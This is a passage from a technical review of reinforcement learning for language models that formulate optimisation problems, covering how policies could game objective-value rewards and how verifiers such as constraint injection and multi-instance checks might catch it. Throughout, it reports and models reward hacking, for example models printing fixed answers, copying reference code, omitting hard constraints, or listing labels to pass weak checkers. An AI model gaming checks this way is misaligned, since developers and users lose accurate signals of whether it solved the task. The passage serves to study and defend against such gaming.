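| 2% | 71% |

A policy could therefore have a low error rate among its matches overall, while wrong formulations earn most of its reward on its hardest problems. The 5% is only an assumption, and hard problems may well produce more visible errors. An audit could settle this by sampling matches only from problems the policy rarely solves.

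## Do policies learn to game the objective value?

Wrong formulations can earn a lot of reward on hard problems, but that doesn't mean training makes them more common. A policy games the reward only if it learns to collect it without solving the stated problem. So far there is no direct evidence that this happens in optimisation modelling. There is also little evidence against it, because none of the pipelines described so far comes with a training curve that compares value matches with audited correctness.

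### Chance, habit and avoidance

A wrong formulation may earn reward by chance, as when a bakery rollout omits the limit on bread demand and still returns the correct value of 11. If the policy is no more likely to omit such limits at the end of training than at the start, this is luck and not gaming. Any reward based on a single objective value allows such chance matches.

If leaving out demand limits often earns reward, training may also teach the policy to leave them out even on problems where they bind. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *STEPORLM* that correct final answers "can reinforce flawed reasoning", and give this as a reason to supervise the steps as well as the answer.

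A policy can also learn to exploit other parts of a reward, such as by adding needless binary variables to its formulations to earn SIRL's bonus. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that every term added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit. But SIRL gives the bonus only when the objective value matches, so adding variables can't substitute for a right answer.

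Finally, a policy may avoid writing an optimisation model. It could work out the optimum in its reasoning and print the number, or write a loop that tries every plan. This is easiest under the reward used for STORM, a 4-billion-parameter model from *CALM Before the STORM* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2025). The reward is 1 if the final answer in the text matches the label and 0 otherwise, so a matching number worked out in the reasoning earns full reward even if no program ran. OptiMind's reward can be gamed in a similar way because it is based on the program's printed output.

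Requiring a solver call would not close these openings completely. A program could hand Gurobi a model whose objective is the constant 11 and print the result. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes a reward that scores the declared mathematics separately from the code, and one of its checks is that the objective depends on the decision variables. That check would catch the constant, though not an objective of 11 + x with x fixed at zero. (The existence of such a check is not evidence that any policy has tried the trick.)

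### When does it pay to leave out a constraint?

A value check gives a policy no general incentive to drop constraints. Rollouts with and without the bread limit earn the same reward when the limit is non-binding, but only those that include it match the correct objective value when it binds. Training therefore favours including the constraint on balance, as long as the policy can write it reliably.

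This changes if the constraint is hard to write. Suppose omitting it leaves the objective value unchanged on a share q of training problems, and trying to include it gives the right value on a share c. If the rest of the formulation is correct, omission gets a higher average reward whenever q is greater than c. (Normalising rewards within groups, as GRPO does, shifts the exact threshold.) In Li and Hai's test with deliberately damaged formulations, 42% of omissions left the value unchanged. At that rate, the policy would get more reward by omitting any constraint that it gets right less than 42% of the time. The routing rule against closed loops is a plausible example, because it is awkward to write and solutions to small instances often satisfy it even when it is left out.

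Partial credit for code that runs makes omission more attractive. Suppose that attempts at a difficult constraint give the right value 45% of the time, a wrong value 25% of the time and a crash 30% of the time, while omission gives the right value 42% of the time and never crashes. The average rewards are then:

| Reward | Attempt the constraint | Omit it |
|---|---|---|
| Value match only | 0.45 | 0.42 |
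| SIRL, first stage | 2.10 | 2.34 |

The example uses invented probabilities for whether the attempts succeed or fail, but it suggests looking for gaming in constraints that are difficult for the policy and seldom bind.

A similar pressure exists in reinforcement learning for code that runs on graphics processors. *Kevin* (2025) reports that in early experiments, smaller models often copied the reference implementation instead of writing their own. According to the paper, when a model can't produce a correct program, the copies are likely to be the only outputs with positive reward, and normalisation then reinforces them disproportionately.

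The developers switched to a stronger base model, but it learned a subtler shortcut, rewriting the simple operations and leaving the computationally heavy ones to the existing library. The developers then gave zero reward to any output that used the library's own operators. An optimisation policy normally has no reference program to copy, so its shortcuts are less dependable.

### What the optimisation papers report

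Papers on these pipelines mostly discuss gaming as a risk rather than an observed behaviour. Chen and colleagues mention reward hacking, the usual name for gaming, as a weakness of rewards based on human preferences, and present verifiable rewards as the more objective alternative. Zhang and colleagues warn that wrong labels and ambiguous texts can reinforce incorrect formulations. Neither paper reports that hard-coded answers or skipped solver calls became more common during training.

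Some models avoid the solver even before they are trained on objective values. Tang and colleagues had four graduate students study 50 responses from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the model that later became STORM. One recurring flaw was that the model wrote down the mathematics and then solved it by hand. In a problem about assigning workers to tasks, the model's reasoning was that there were few enough combinations to try them all without writing Python. On the easier test sets, avoiding code was a more common flaw than poor modelling. OptiMind's base model may have had a related habit, since one of the hints Zhang and colleagues show for a transport problem is not to use brute force.

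STORM's reward would also have credited correct answers calculated by hand, but during reinforcement learning the policy avoided code less often, used more code blocks and wrote shorter responses. This is probably because a solver is more reliable than long arithmetic in words, so using it earned more reward.

The reward may not be the only cause, however. Before reinforcement learning, the team had fine-tuned the model on solutions in which a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had redirected it towards the solver. A control model, fine-tuned on its own unguided solutions and then given the same reinforcement learning, stayed wordy, relied less on code and learned more slowly. Tang and colleagues don't report how many rewarded answers involved no solver, so either model may still have worked out some answers by hand.

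The closest thing to a test for harmful habits is the human analysis by Guan and colleagues, which covers outputs from before and after training. The 516 problems came from OptiBench, another collection of word problems. Besides classifying errors, the annotators judged separately whether the code had the right constraints and the right objective. The table sets their judgements beside the value-match scores on OptiBench:

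| | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value matches | 41.2% | 63.0% | 61.0% |
| Right constraints in the code | 58.3% | 59.7% | 78.7% |
| Right objective in the code | 81.4% | 87.8% | 78.7% |

Value matches rose by almost 22 points, while constraint accuracy rose by 1.4 points, or about seven problems out of 516. The model trained by imitation had nearly the same match rate as the one trained by reinforcement learning, but got the constraints right far more often. The reward seems to have done little to teach constraints, but there is no sign that it taught the policy to drop them, which should have lowered constraint accuracy.

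The large rise in matches is not a sign of gaming either. Before training, the annotators judged 51.6% of outputs fully correct but only 41.2% matched, so some correct outputs probably failed to match for reasons such as the format of the answer. In a separate comparison in the paper, the untrained model scored 59.3% on OptiBench when it had to reason explicitly before writing code. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from how the model presented its answer.

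After training, 63.0% of outputs had a matching objective value, but only 59.7% had the right constraints. This gap would mean that at least 3% of outputs were wrong formulations with a matching value, some perhaps helped by the 5% tolerance, but it is not reliable. The annotators also judged 63.4% of outputs fully correct, which is impossible if only 59.7% had the right constraints, so the two analyses must have used different standards or samples. The most important comparison is how many matching outputs were wrong before and after training, and Guan and colleagues report neither figure.

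Two further observations count against widespread gaming. First, the code that Guan and colleagues' model generated stayed roughly the same length during training. A policy that had learned to print bare answers would have written much shorter programs, but a single missing constraint would hardly affect the length. Second, OptiMind-RL's accuracy on the first attempt, without hints, rose on all three cleaned test sets, by 5.7, 20.3 and 9.0 points. A model that generally dropped constraints would have failed to match the reference value wherever those constraints bind. Dropping only constraints that rarely bind would not show up in these scores. The experts' audit of 30 matching outputs was too small to rule this out, and nobody audited the base model in the same way.

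### An experiment with logical rules

The closest controlled experiment is in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), where a model must infer a rule from examples. The model receives descriptions of trains, such as the colours of their cars, with each train labelled eastbound or westbound. It must then write a short logical rule that explains the labels, for instance that a train is eastbound if it has a red car.

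A simple checker applies the rule to the given trains and compares the results with the labels. It also accepts an output that just lists the answers, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound". Helff and colleagues call this a shortcut, and they detect it by applying the same output to a copy of the task in which every train and car has a new name but the same properties. A rule about red cars still works on the copy, but a list of the old names fails.

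The team trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, an open 7-billion-parameter model, for about 500 steps each. The runs differed only in the checker. One copy earned reward for passing on the original names and the other for passing on the renamed task. The maximum reward was 10, and the team tracked both scores in both runs.

In the run with the simple checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The score on the original names then kept rising while the score on the renamed task levelled off. By the end, the gap was about 3.5 points and still growing. In the run with the renamed task, the gap stayed close to zero. Because only the checker differed, this is good evidence that the weak check caused the shortcuts, but it comes from one pair of runs with one fairly small model.

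Helff and colleagues also tested existing models on 1,000 tasks at four levels of difficulty. The number of shortcuts was:

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

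GPT-5 mini took 0 shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high, according to the paper's text (the breakdown by difficulty adds up to 83). The share of hard tasks it genuinely solved also rose, from 8% to 44%. Some shortcuts were plain lists. Others looked like rules but named individual cars, such as one that made a train eastbound if it had car 0_1 or any of several other named cars.

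Eight models took no shortcuts, and as far as Helff and colleagues know, none of them had gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This comparison is weaker than the training experiment because the team had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and because two Olmo 3 models that did have such training also took no shortcuts. Olmo 3.1, which was trained this way for longer, took 13.

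### How far does the analogy go?

In the train task, the question includes the labels, so a model can always pass the simple checker by copying them. In optimisation modelling, the policy has to produce a number it isn't shown, and even leaving out a constraint changed that number in most of Li and Hai's cases. A policy that works out the number itself still has to solve the problem.

Repeated training on the same problems could weaken this protection, because the policy might memorise the rewarded number for each problem's text. Guan and colleagues went through their training problems only once, so their policy had little opportunity to memorise them.

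A majority vote removes the protection. If most of OR-R1's rollouts for a problem printed zero, those rollouts would earn the voting reward, and the policy could converge on an answer unrelated to the problem. OR-R1's accuracy rose during training, so there is no sign that this happened, but the analogy with the train task is much closer here.

The checks in both settings are also weak because they test an output on a single case, but the remedy doesn't transfer directly. Only changing the numbers could expose a bakery formulation that lacks the demand limit, because renaming cakes and bread doesn't affect the objective value.

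Helff and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can find and amplify a reliable shortcut. Whether it also amplifies one that works only some of the time is still unknown. The arithmetic above suggests that it could, but only where honest attempts succeed less often than the shortcut does.

### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

The effect of a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, depends on whether the wrong formulation earns more than the right one. If training maximises the average reward R minus β times the KL divergence, and runs until no further improvement is possible, the final probabilities of two outputs a and b satisfy

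π(a)/π(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] · exp((R(a) − R(b))/β),

where π₀ is the starting policy. If a bakery rollout without the bread limit earns the same reward as a correct one, the exponential is 1, and the two keep their original proportions. The penalty thus counteracts a random drift towards omission.

The KL penalty offers little protection once a wrong output gets a higher reward than the correct one. With SIRL's β of 0.005, a one-point difference in reward multiplies the ratio of the wrong output's probability to the correct one's by e²⁰⁰ at the optimum, and Guan and colleagues use a β of only 0.001. Real training stops long before it reaches this optimum, so in practice the penalty slows the shift towards the wrong output but doesn't remove the incentive.

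Another gap in SIRL's Partial KL is that it does not penalise the reasoning. It compares only the probabilities that the trained and starting models assign to the mathematics and code, given the preceding reasoning. If that reasoning has already dismissed a constraint, the starting model would probably omit it from the code too, so the penalty would be small. SIRL's ablation measured the penalty's effect on accuracy and execution, but not on gaming.

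The size of the KL term also does not show whether a model is gaming its reward. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained one model on mathematics problems with the answer hidden in the problem's ID number, and another on the same problems without it. The first model learned to copy the answer, but the KL term rose in much the same way for both. In another experiment, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. The model kept its reasoning intact and put a minus sign in front of the result.

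### A measurement that would show gaming

To detect gaming, researchers would have to track how many rollouts are wrong and still match. The match rate alone can't show this. Neither can the share of wrong formulations that match, because training removes the errors that change the value and leaves the others behind. Here are two imaginary outcomes of training from the same starting point:

| Share of all rollouts | Before | After, without gaming | After, with gaming |
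|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 72% | 65% |
| Wrong, value differs | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| Wrong, value matches | 5% | 5% | 12% |
| Total matches | 55% | 77% | 77% |

Both outcomes have the same match rate, and in both the share of wrong formulations that match has risen. They differ only in the third row. In the first outcome the old coincidental matches have only persisted, while in the second coincidental matches have become more common.

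To fill in that row, experts or a trusted reference model would have to judge the matching outputs from several points in training. With one rollout from each of about 250 problems at each point, this audit would detect a rise from 5% to 12% about 80% of the time. It should continue late into training, because the gap in Helff and colleagues' experiment appeared only halfway through. A program could check for avoidance by recording every solver call and comparing the solver's objective value with the printed number.

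Such a study could follow the design of *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to a fine-tuned model and tracks both the reward and a trusted judgement of correctness. This separates failures caused by reinforcement learning from those already present in the starting model. In that paper, hacked outputs were especially common among outputs whose reward had risen above the starting model's.

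Even a rise in the third row could have a cause other than gaming. If training teaches the policy to write code that runs, some wrong formulations that used to crash will begin to match. A second training run from the same starting model, with a stricter reward that also checks constraints, would help separate this effect from gaming.

A first comparison needs no new training because OptiMind-RL, its base model GPT-OSS-20B and the cleaned test sets are all public. Reviewers could audit matching outputs from both models on the same problems.

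## Does testing individual constraints make the reward harder to game?

A bakery formulation without the bread limit earns full reward because the value check depends only on the best plan. Luo and colleagues add a check called constraint injection, which inserts a chosen plan into the generated formulation and has the solver determine whether that plan is feasible, regardless of which plan is best. They used it to train VRPCoder, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes Gurobi programs for vehicle routing.

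### Testing a formulation with chosen plans

The verifier runs the policy's program to obtain the Gurobi model, copies it and replaces the copy's objective with a constant. It then adds constraints that fix the decision variables. To test a plan of no cakes and four trays of bread, for example, it would add x = 0 and y = 4. The formulation accepts the plan if the solver finds the modified model feasible, and rejects it otherwise.

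Each practice problem comes with one plan that satisfies every rule and at least one plan that breaks a single kind of rule. If the formulation rejects the first, it contains an invented or overly strict constraint. If it accepts one of the others, a constraint is missing or too loose. For the bakery, the test plans could be:

| Oven hours | Plan (x, y) | Rule broken | Correct formulation |
|---|---|---|---|
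| 4 | (0, 4) | none | accepts |
| 4 | (3, 2) | oven hours | rejects |
| 4 | (4, 0) | cake flour | rejects |
| 9 | (0, 6) | bread demand | rejects |

A rollout that adds x ≥ y still returns 11, but it fails the first test because it rejects (0, 4). Testing with the optimum, (3, 1), would not detect the added constraint, because (3, 1) satisfies it. Luo and colleagues use one feasible plan per problem, so an invented constraint goes undetected if that plan satisfies it.

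Testing the bread limit requires a different instance. With four oven hours, any plan with more than five trays of bread also breaks the oven limit, so even a formulation without the bread limit would reject it. With nine hours, (0, 6) breaks only the bread limit, and the faulty formulation accepts it.

At nine hours, the value check would also catch this omission, because the correct formulation returns 19 and the faulty one returns 21. At six hours, only injection catches it, because both formulations return 15, from three trays of each product, but only the faulty one accepts (0, 6). Li and Hai prove that re-solving with new data misses any constraint that never binds on the instances tried.

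Injection also catches the formulation that swaps cakes and bread throughout. That formulation gives the right objective value whatever the profits and limits are, but it allows only three trays of bread, so it rejects (0, 4).

Each faulty plan breaks only one rule. If a plan broke two, a formulation that omitted one of the constraints could still reject the plan for violating the other. Errors can still mask each other. A formulation that adds x ≥ y and omits the bread limit still rejects (0, 6), but only because of the added constraint. The valid plan (0, 4) exposes that constraint, since the formulation rejects it too. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't cover every error caused by interactions between constraints.

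### From trays to delivery routes

In most of the routing formulations, a binary variable x[i,j,k] is 1 if vehicle k drives directly from stop i to stop j. Luo and colleagues cover 21 kinds of routing problem, with features such as time windows, several depots, and paired pickups and deliveries. Experts wrote a reference model for each kind. A simple heuristic, based mainly on visiting the nearest customer next, builds a feasible set of routes. If the heuristic fails, Gurobi runs for up to 15 seconds to find a feasible set.

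Perturbation rules then turn the feasible routes into faulty ones. Some rules leave the problem's numbers unchanged. One removes a customer from its route, and another puts customers on a closed loop that never visits the depot. For pickups and deliveries, a rule can place a delivery before its pickup or move it to a different vehicle. The pipeline discards the case unless the reference model accepts the original routes and rejects each faulty version.

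Limits on capacity or distance usually need changed numbers, because the vehicles may have so much room to spare that moving a customer breaks nothing. In one of the paper's examples, two routes carry loads of 14.5 and 16.1. Moving a customer changes the loads to 18.0 and 12.6. The procedure sets the capacity 85% of the way from the first route's old load to its new one:

14.5 + 0.85 × (18.0 − 14.5) ≈ 17.48.

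Both original routes fit within this capacity, but the load of 18.0 does not. The test is fairly strict because the limit is close to the violating load, though a program with any capacity from 16.1 to just under 18 would pass it.

The policy's program hard-codes the problem's numbers, so the pipeline changes the instance first and then writes the problem text from it. Each changed instance becomes a separate practice problem that tests only one limit. In the bakery example, a rollout for the four-hour problem could omit the bread limit and still earn full reward. It would lose reward for that omission only on the nine-hour problem.

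Fixing the order of the customers is not always enough to test capacity. The solver could let a second vehicle take over partway along the overloaded route, so that neither vehicle carries more than 17.48. A program with a capacity limit would then accept the plan, and the verifier would wrongly conclude that the limit was missing. For a plan that breaks a rule, the verifier therefore adds

x[u,v,k] = x[v,w,k] for every vehicle k

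whenever a route goes from customer u to v to w. This keeps the sequence on one vehicle. For the feasible plan, it leaves the choice of vehicle open, because identical vehicles are interchangeable and a correct program may number them differently. If the vehicles differ in capacity or cost, both kinds of plan specify the vehicle for each leg between customers.

The constraint tests miss some errors. They mostly leave the legs to and from the depot free, so the value check has to catch mistakes there, which it can do only if they change the optimum. Injection also can't test penalties for late arrival, because they are part of the objective that the verifier removes. A verifier could catch some of these errors by evaluating the original objective at the injected plan and comparing the result with the known value. In the bakery example, the plan (0, 4) should earn 8.

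### The reward and the training

The first of the verifier's two jobs is to filter the data for supervised fine-tuning. This data came from the 7,347 matching programs mentioned earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them from problem texts that they had themselves derived from the reference models. Removing the 550 programs that failed injection left 6,797 for training.

Apart from the basic routing rules, the missing constraints mainly concerned time windows (56 programs), the rule that deliveries come before return pickups (44) and vehicle capacity (30). The 100 programs that were too strict failed mainly on distance limits (40) and vehicle capacity (38). These counts come from the verifier, so they include any false alarms.

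Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the 6,797 programs and then applied GRPO with eight rollouts per problem. The verifier's second job is to supply the reward:

R = 0.2·B + 0.5·V + 0.3·J.

B is 1 if the program builds a valid Gurobi model, V is 1 if its objective value matches the reference model's, and J is the share of test plans that the formulation classifies correctly. The team sampled six rollouts per problem from the fine-tuned model and kept the 716 problems whose rollouts earned different rewards.

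### Results on VRPBench

The team also built VRPBench, a collection of 700 routing problems in four parts:

- 310 new problems from the training generator
- 66 problems that combine familiar rules in ways absent from training
- 74 problems from public research libraries, cut down to between 5 and 12 customers
- 250 problems from other collections, including MAMO, IndustryOR and OptMATH

The score is the share of problems on which a model's first program returns the right value, within 0.001:

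| Model | Generator | New combinations | Libraries | External | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.8% | 89.4% | 91.9% | 96.4% | 95.0% |
| VRPCoder, after GRPO | 96.1% | 97.0% | 93.2% | 88.0% | 93.0% |
| VRPCoder, fine-tuned only | 92.3% | 89.4% | 82.4% | 85.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 42.4% | 79.7% | 58.8% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.3% | 7.6% | 51.4% | 45.6% | 36.3% |
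| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.6% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 32.8% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.8% | 6.1% | 12.2% | 27.2% | 18.6% |
| SIRL, 32B | 8.7% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| ORLM, 8B | 3.9% | 0% | 12.2% | 7.6% | 5.7% |
| SIRL, 8B | 1.9% | 0% | 0% | 13.2% | 5.6% |
| OptMATH's model, 7B | 1.0% | 0% | 2.7% | 8.4% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, the base model | 0% | 0% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

VRPCoder's lead over SIRL and ORLM comes mostly from its training on routing problems, since a version trained without injection scored 89.0%, also far ahead of both. Gemini's score on the first two parts is probably inflated. Gemini was one of the two models that wrote the problem texts and programs, and the pipeline kept a problem only if the resulting program passed both checks.

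VRPCoder's weakest result on the external problems was for travelling-salesman problems with time windows, a type it had never trained on, where it solved 74% of 50 problems. It solved all 50 routing problems drawn from MAMO, IndustryOR and OptMATH.

### How much did the injection reward add?

Removing injection lowered the final score from 93.0% to 89.0% overall and from 88.0% to 80.4% on the external problems. But this comparison removes injection from the data filter as well as from the reward. Converting the scores into numbers of solved problems separates the two stages:

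| | After fine-tuning | After GRPO | Gain from GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All problems, without injection | 599 | 623 | 24 |
| All problems, with injection | 619 | 651 | 32 |
| External problems, without injection | 199 | 201 | 2 |
| External problems, with injection | 213 | 220 | 7 |

The final difference was 28 problems. A difference of 20 already existed before reinforcement learning began, and it came from the cleaner fine-tuning data, even though the unfiltered data had 550 more programs. GRPO with injection then gained eight more problems than GRPO without it, but a second training run could plausibly change that difference. On the new combinations, GRPO gained eight problems without injection and five with it.

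Even those eight extra problems can't be credited to the reward alone, because the two GRPO runs started from different fine-tuned models and used different practice problems, 716 with injection and 855 without. A cleaner experiment would use the same starting model and problems for both runs and change only the reward.

VRPBench's scoring could also hide a benefit, because it counts value matches and a policy that stopped omitting non-binding constraints would score no higher. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this score compresses their constraint-level feedback into a single success signal. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2025) offers two finer measures. Constraint precision is the share of generated constraints that appear in the reference, and constraint recall is the share of reference constraints that the model reproduces. If we count only the bakery's three stated limits, a formulation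 that omits the bread limit has 100% precision and 67% recall, while one that includes all three but adds x ≥ y has 75% precision and 100% recall.

Applying injection to the matching outputs of both trained versions would measure gaming more directly. The first two parts of VRPBench come from the same generator as the training data, so their test plans should already exist. If the version trained without injection failed more of these tests after GRPO than before, that would be evidence of the gaming described earlier. Luo and colleagues report only the value matches, so their experiment shows that injection helps produce a better routing model, but not whether it prevents gaming.

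### Partial credit for a missing constraint

The reward adds its three terms together, so a formulation that fails injection can still earn most of the total. Suppose a problem has three test plans, one feasible and two faulty. A formulation that omits the rule against closed loops but returns the right value classifies two of the three correctly:

| Rollout | Building | Value | Injection | Total |
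|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Rule omitted, value matches | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Wrong value, one test failed | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If a group contains four correct rollouts and four with the omission, GRPO turns the 0.1 gap in reward into advantages of +1 and −1, and training discourages the omission. If the group instead contains two correct rollouts, two with the omission and four worse ones, the advantages are about +1.17, +0.81 and −0.99, so the update reinforces the omission as well as the correct formulation. If only rollouts that passed every check earned reward, the two correct ones in this second group would get +1.73 and the other six −0.58.

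Partial credit can also make it worthwhile to omit a difficult constraint. Take the earlier example, in which attempts at the constraint match 45% of the time and crash 30% of the time, while omission matches 42% of the time and never crashes. Suppose again that there are three test plans, and that an omission or a failed attempt that runs misclassifies one of them. The average rewards are:

| Reward | Attempt the constraint | Omit it |
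|---|---|---|
| Building 0.2, value 0.5, no injection | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Building 0.2, value 0.5, injection 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Building 0.2, value 0.3, injection 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 1 if every check passes, otherwise 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

Adding injection or giving it more weight doesn't remove the incentive to omit the constraint in this example, because the omission still passes two tests while a crash passes none. If the crashing attempts ran but returned wrong values, attempting the constraint would average 0.67 under Luo and colleagues' weights, making it the better choice. Fine-tuning that teaches the policy to write working code therefore offers some protection.

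A formulation could also earn injection credit by rejecting every plan. On a pickup-and-delivery problem with one feasible plan and four faulty ones, a formulation with two contradictory constraints would correctly reject all four faulty plans. If the program still counted as a valid Gurobi model, it would earn 0.2 + 0.3 × 4/5 = 0.44. A serious attempt that returned a wrong value and failed two of the five tests would earn 0.38. Withholding all injection credit from any formulation that rejects the feasible plan would close this loophole.

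Models have exploited partial credit in ordinary programming tasks. *Agnostics* (2025) describes a system for training models to write code in any programming language. In one experiment, a program received a reward of 0.2 if it ran without an error but gave a wrong output, and 1 if it passed every test. Reward from partial credit rose faster than reward from passing every test. In the outputs that the researchers inspected, the models often called their answer a "draft" and printed a fixed string such as "0". VRPCoder's reward for building a model is also 0.2.

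Partial credit can misdirect training even when nobody sees the model obviously gaming the reward. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared rewarding the share of tests passed with rewarding only programs that passed them all. Across four combinations of model and algorithm, the effect of partial credit on first-attempt accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 0.3.

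They then examined 392 problems on which no rollout had passed every test. In 225 of them, at least one program whose approach the language model DeepSeek-R1 labelled unpromising had a positive advantage, while one it labelled nearly correct had a negative advantage. In one case, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, and a program with a small logical error passed none.

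VRPCoder shows no sign of having collapsed into such behaviour, since its accuracy rose during GRPO. The fine-tuned model it started from already solved 88% of the benchmark, so fully correct rollouts were probably common enough to outscore the rest. But the selection of practice problems doesn't guarantee a fully correct rollout, because it requires only that rewards differ, and partial credit can make them differ even when every rollout is wrong. An all-or-nothing reward would be safer against omissions, but problems without a fully correct rollout would then provide no training signal.

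### What the verifier needs to know

One of the main attractions of the value check is that it works whatever a formulation's variables are called. Injection loses this advantage because the verifier has to find the decision variables before it can fix their values. Luo and colleagues therefore instruct the policy to name its routing variable x, to index it by origin and destination and then by vehicle where needed, and to include every location. If a problem text labels its locations with letters, the verifier also needs a table that maps them to the program's numbers.

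This scheme doesn't accommodate a correct formulation that uses different variables, such as one variable for each complete route. The data filter discards programs whose variables it can't match. During GRPO, such a program would presumably lose the injection part of its reward, which would push the policy towards one style of modelling.

The method also needs a reference model and suitable perturbation rules for every kind of problem, and new rules can take a lot of work. With split deliveries, for example, several vehicles may serve one customer, so visiting that customer twice is no longer an error, and the solver can fix an overload by redistributing the goods. The team had to design separate tests for this case, including one that catches a program in which a vehicle delivers goods to a customer it never visits.

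This effort is worthwhile for routing because a few constraint types recur across thousands of instances. The 53 problem generators behind OptMATH would be a natural next step because they already supply formulations and data. For a mixed collection such as OR-Instruct, experts would have to write or check a reference model for nearly every problem before they could trust the test plans.

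## Does solving several instances expose wrong formulations?

Constraint injection needs agreed variable names and a set of test plans for every kind of problem. A simpler option is to keep the value check and repeat it on new data. The pipeline runs the same program on several instances and compares each returned value with the correct one. For the bakery, the new instances could have different numbers of oven hours:

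| Oven hours | Correct formulation | Without the demand limit | With x ≥ y added | Program that prints 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 5 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| 9 | 19 | 21 | 15 | 11 |

With five hours, both wrong formulations still return the correct value, because the best plan, three trays of cakes and two of bread, is within the demand limit and has more cakes than bread. With nine hours, the correct plan has five trays of bread, but the formulation without the demand limit gives six and the one with x ≥ y gives only three. A program that always prints 11 fails on both new instances, much as lists of train names failed once Helff and colleagues renamed the trains.

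### How quickly do wrong formulations drop out?

Suppose a wrong formulation matches the correct value on a randomly drawn instance with probability q. If a pipeline draws k instances independently and requires a match on all of them, the formulation survives with probability

q · q · … · q = qᵏ.

Suppose the oven hours are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. The formulation without the demand limit matches up to eight hours, so q is 0.8 and it matches on all five draws 33% of the time. The formulation with x ≥ y matches up to six hours, and on all five draws 8% of the time. The program that prints 11 matches only at four hours, so it matches on all five draws once in 100,000 attempts.

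Drawing more instances doesn't help if q is 1. If the oven is never free for more than eight hours, the demand limit never binds, and a formulation without it passes on every instance the pipeline tries. The formulation that swaps cakes and bread throughout also passes every time, because its objective value is correct for any data.

An average value of q can therefore be misleading. Suppose that 20 of 100 wrong formulations match on every instance and each of the other 80 matches on 10% of instances. On average, 28 of the 100 would pass a check on one instance, and just over 20 would pass on all three if three were used. If all 100 had the same q of 0.28, only about two would pass on all three. Adding more instances would not reduce the number below 20, because 20 of the formulations match on every instance.

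Small changes in the data are especially likely to leave the same constraints non-binding. In *ReLoop*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 190 retail inventory problems from 38 templates, each with five numerical variants that differ by up to 15%. They pose each variant as a separate problem, so they don't run one program on all five. If every number in the bakery problem varied by up to 15%, the oven would be free for at most 4.6 hours and the flour would last for at least 2.55 trays. The best plan would never include more than 2.05 trays of bread, and the demand limit would be at least 4.25, so neither of the two wrong formulations would ever fail.

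A pipeline with a reference model can choose instances by removing one constraint at a time from that model and searching for data where the removal changes the optimum. Two instances are enough for the bakery's three limits, because the oven and flour limits bind at four hours and the flour and demand limits bind at nine. This search covers missing constraints, but it cannot cover every constraint that a policy might wrongly add, because nobody can list those in advance.

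### What the check needs

The program must be able to accept new data. The bakery program shown earlier has the numbers 4, 3 and 5 written into its constraints, and nothing in the code marks the 4 as oven hours. A reusable version would read the number from a data structure that the pipeline supplies:

```python
m.addConstr(x + y <= data["oven_hours"])
```

The prompt then has to specify what each data item is called and how it is stored. This restricts the policy less than constraint injection does, since the policy can still choose its own decision variables.

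The pipeline also needs the correct value for every new instance, which usually requires a reference model. The generators behind OptMATH could supply both the formulations and the data. OR-Instruct is less suitable because its programs contain mistakes, and a wrong reference model repeats its mistake on every instance. If the bakery's reference model omits the flour limit, it returns 12, 15 and 27 for four, five and nine oven hours. A rollout with the same omission matches all three values, and a correct rollout matches none.

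Adding instances can make a wrong reference model more harmful. In an instance with three oven hours or fewer, the flour limit doesn't bind, so a correct rollout happens to match the wrong reference and earns the reward. It loses that reward if the pipeline requires a match on every instance.

Rewarding the share of instances matched would bring back the partial-credit problem of constraint injection, because each of the two wrong formulations would receive two-thirds of the full reward on the three bakery instances in the table. Both would receive nothing if the reward required a match on all three.

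### Single and multiple instances in DCP-Bench-Open

The clearest measurements of how often one instance fails to expose a wrong formulation come from an evaluation rather than training. *DCP-Bench-Open* (Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns, 2025) contains 164 problems, such as scheduling, packing and puzzles, in which the decisions take discrete values. For 23 of them it includes several instances, 167 in total. The language model sees one instance as an example and writes a program that assumes the data are already loaded. The evaluation then runs that program on the hidden instances as well.

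This check is stricter than a value match. The program must print a solution that satisfies every constraint of the reference model and, where the problem has an objective, reaches the optimal value. It would catch the bakery formulation that returns the right profit with a plan to bake more bread than customers will buy. It misses an omitted constraint if the printed plan happens to satisfy it, so the hidden instances still matter.

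Accuracy on the 23 problems was as follows:

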